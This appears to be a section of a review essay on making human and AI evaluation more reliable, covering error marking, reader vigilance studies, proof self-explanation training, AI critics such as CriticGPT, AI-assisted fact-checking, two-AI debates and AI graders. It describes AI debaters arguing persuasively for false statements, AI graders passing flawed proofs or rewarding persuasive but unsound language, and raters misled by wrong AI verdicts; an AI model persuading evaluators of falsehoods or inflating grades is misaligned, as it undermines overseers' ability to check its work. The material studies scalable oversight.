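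Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking separates similar systems better than a plain scale does, but their example shows only a slight improvement. Two Chinese–English systems were 0.04 points apart on the plain scale and, by the published averages, 0.29 points apart in error marks. The two scales have different ranges, so the gaps need to be compared as shares of the distance between the best and worst machine systems. That share is 29% on the plain scale and 35% in error marks.

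The two methods disagreed more about single segments, where their scores correlated at only about 0.5. This disagreement matters to a developer who trains a model on individual ratings, but the experiment can't show which method was right because the error marks were used as the standard.

Error marking seems to make raters more consistent. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of raters of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, and describes this as significantly better than with simpler scores. Raters still varied a lot in strictness, with the harshest Chinese–English rater deducting an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50.

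The main drawback of error marking is the professional time it takes. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) uses error marking only for its main results and plain scores from professionals for its secondary tests, because plain scores are cheaper and quicker. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking requires about 950 marked segments per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

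The method also needs text to highlight, so raters can't use it to mark an argument's missing warrant. A translator can spot an omission by looking at the original text, but an argument has no original to compare with.

### Making readers judge every sentence

Psychologists have tested several ways to make readers more alert to false statements in fiction. In these experiments, people read stories with factual errors and later take a general-knowledge quiz. They often repeat the errors in the quiz, even those that contradict well-known facts.

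Marsh and Fazio found that warning readers about the errors in stories did not reduce how many they repeated. Using simpler stories, written for schoolchildren, did not help either, although it should have left readers more attention for checking. Readers repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still repeated some.

Giving people more time can increase errors. When the stories appeared more slowly, readers repeated more of the stories' errors in the later quiz. They repeated fewer when they had to mark whether each sentence contained an error.

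Pointing to the doubtful phrases didn't work either. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed in red some of the phrases that needed checking, so readers only had to decide whether they were correct. Readers became more likely to repeat the errors printed in red. Software that highlights suspicious claims for raters could have the same effect unless raters also have to judge each claim.

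These experiments measured what people repeated afterwards, not how they would have scored the stories. We also can't tell from fewer repeated errors whether readers became too suspicious of true sentences. Judging each sentence separately suits false facts better than contradictions, which involve two sentences. Frick and Schüler's readers judged every sentence and still missed 43% of the contradictions.

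### Training people to explain each step

Inglis and Alcock had suggested that students accept bad proofs because they don't work out why each line follows from earlier ones. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) tested a short training based on this idea. The training teaches students to explain each line of a proof using earlier lines or what they already know, shows them an example, and lets them practise on another proof without feedback.

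In the first experiment, 76 mathematics students either spent about 20 minutes on the training or read about the history of triangles. They all then studied a proof, commented on it line by line and took a test on it. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. The trained students also supplied more unstated warrants, giving an average of 6.0 explanations that drew on a definition or theorem missing from the text, compared with 3.2 in the other group.

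A second experiment recorded the eye movements of 28 students as they read silently. The trained students moved their eyes between lines more often than the control group, as the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment had.

The benefit was smaller in ordinary lectures. Among 107 first-year students who had 15 minutes with a booklet, the trained group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.35 higher on another proof 20 days later. That is still a good result for such a short training, whereas the short trainings in recognising machine-written text barely raised accuracy.

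However, Hodds and colleagues tested how well students understood sound proofs, not whether they rejected faulty ones. People who get better at supplying warrants might also become more forgiving, like the mathematicians who filled in the missing theorem in "The Gap" and accepted the argument. A developer could guard against this by having raters write down each warrant they supply and say whether the author was entitled to leave it out.

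### Help from an AI critic

An AI critique can draw a rater's attention to a flaw they overlooked or don't know enough to see. Judges of competition proofs already work with AI lists of possible gaps. In an early experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code.

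OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, which other contractors then reviewed. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the model CriticGPT did. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training answers that raters had called flawless, although most of those answers weren't code.

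CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors who worked alone. The assisted contractors caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they mainly improved on its critiques by removing false alarms.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind project, compared different kinds of help with checking facts. Careful human raters first established which of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They then showed different parts of its output to different groups of ordinary online raters. The comparison covers the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was lowest.

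Showing people the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the evidence were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help.

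People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, at 84 to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and overall the two effects roughly cancelled out. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers. Raters who see only the evidence have to decide for themselves, and a page of search results may contain the right answer even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

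In a later round with the same pool of raters, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate on the difficult sentences. By then, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably because of practice, although the people who came back may also have been the better raters. A developer would need to keep testing whether its raters benefit from the help.

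### Debates between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. Unlike the two-sided explanations described earlier, a debate lets each side reply to the other.

Early results on debate were mixed, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Debates did help in studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had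 no extra information, judges often did no better than when they answered alone.

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the safety of "mirror life", without giving them any secret text. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges, who had no expertise in the topic, each chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

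The debate corrected some judges' mistaken beliefs, raising the share who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, which was as likely to be false as true. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain is less impressive when compared with random guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If 92 people guessed at random, 46 would be right on average, and 53 or more would not be unusual. Carro and colleagues designed the experiment so that about half of the judges would start with the right general belief, and the comparison group started near 50%. The debate group's lower start may therefore have been partly due to chance, and it left more room to improve.

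The difference between the final scores of the debate group and the comparison group could also be due to chance. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

Debates didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, in which raters saw the fact-checker argue for both verdicts on a sentence. This didn't change the raters' accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the debate.

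With a debate, raters have up to 600 more words to read before each verdict. Debate also needs two opposing answers, which a rater marking a single essay doesn't have. Two AIs could instead argue over whether the essay's weakest step follows, but someone would first have to find that step.

### Letting an AI do the grading

An AI grader doesn't get tired and costs little, so it could replace people who skim. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called ProofAutoGrader, built from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It grades competition proofs using a correct solution and grading guidelines. The paper compares it with human experts on 840 proofs by 14 AI models. Its average grade for each model correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones.

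These correlations describe averages over 30 problems, which can be accurate even if single grades are not. Suppose the AI's grade for one proof is typically 2 points off on the 7-point scale, as often too high as too low. The error in an average of 30 such grades is about 2/√30, or 0.4 points. The models' real averages on the easier problems ran from less than 1 point to more than 6, so errors of 0.4 would hardly change the ranking. The correlation would also be perfect if the AI gave every model exactly one point too many.

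ProofAutoGrader missed some high-level logical errors in individual proofs and graded some correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human graders. They also tested models on 1,000 expert-graded proofs without giving them the correct solution or the guidelines. The best model put 54.0% of the proofs in the correct one of four categories, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

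The marking scheme makes a large difference. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experienced competitors graded 435 AI proofs from 0 to 7, and several AI models graded the same proofs. With only general instructions, OpenAI's o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, and DeepSeek R1 scored them 2.58 points too high. With a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, o3's average bias nearly disappeared and R1's fell to 0.73 points.

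ProofGrader, the paper's best grader, combines the scores from several runs. It was still off by 0.926 points on average, barely better than the best single run (0.964). Two experts grading the same proof came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, while o3 came within one point of the experts' score 76.5% of the time.

AI graders can be too lenient with university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 AI proofs, which seven AI judges also graded. Four of the seven were clearly too lenient. The worst, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if the experts also failed every proof it failed, it must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs they rejected. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes rewarded persuasive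 language that lacked sound logic, a common fault of human raters too.

All of these judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, so newer ones may well grade better. But a developer who uses an AI grader still needs some expert grades to find out how lenient it is.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof checker such as Lean replaces the rater in one part of the job, checking whether a proof is valid. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so confident prose doesn't affect the result and a proof with a gap is rejected.

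Lean checks a proof only against the statement that someone has typed in. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is too, but mistakenly enters the converse, that if *n* is a multiple of 3, then *n*² is. Lean will accept a correct proof of the converse. Someone still has to notice that it is the wrong theorem, and most of Selden and Selden's students missed this same mistake on first reading.

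A rater therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it relies on, with what the author meant, which usually takes much less reading than the whole proof. Ma and colleagues warn that automatically translating ordinary proofs into formal language is brittle and very difficult. Most essays and stories have no formal version, because nobody has agreed on exact rules for inferring, say, why a war began.

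### Adding more raters

Taking a majority vote is the simplest remedy, and it works well if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose each rater is wrong about a quarter of the texts. The majority of five is wrong when at least three of them are, and with *p* for one rater's error rate, the probability of that is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.25 this is about 0.10, so five people who are each right 75% of the time would together be right about 90% of the time.

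Jain and colleagues' unaided raters did much worse than that. Individual raters were correct on 75.1% of the sentences, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were correct on 80.6%. Their errors can't have been independent. If every rater got the same 19% of sentences wrong and made independent mistakes on 7% of the rest, one rater would be right about 75% of the time and a majority of five about 81%, which is close to the real figures. A thousand raters would do no better than 81%, because they would all still get the shared 19% wrong.

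The real sentences surely weren't divided so neatly, but some must have fooled most of the people who read them. Many of the errors described in earlier sections are also ones that most raters make. People who don't notice that a question about the Ark names Moses instead of Noah, or who trust an answer because it sounds confident, will outvote the few who avoid these mistakes. Adding raters helps more when crowd workers carelessly click through a story in 13 seconds.

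AI judges share errors too. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), two judges from different companies, Haiku and Flash-Lite, compared 23 pairs of AI systems. Each agreed with the human verdict on 22 pairs, and both were wrong about the same one, so adding the second judge did not correct the error. The paper also cites a finding by Arena that when twelve AI judges were unanimous, they matched the human vote on only 60.6% of comparisons. Some of those disagreements may reflect the voters' taste or carelessness, but a unanimous verdict is clearly weaker evidence when the judges share errors.

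Discussion can make these errors worse. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges deliberate after a debate. When the judges on a panel were all alike, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panels were diverse. Human judges did best with a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but adding AI judges brought no significant gain.

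Combining raters who make different mistakes reduces errors more than adding similar raters. Jain and colleagues let their AI fact-checker decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the 280 least certain ones to people. The AI judged 60.5% of those 280 correctly, and the majority of the human raters judged 71.3% correctly. Combining the two raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%. When the people also saw the AI's search results and evidence, accuracy rose to 91.3%. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, as this one was.
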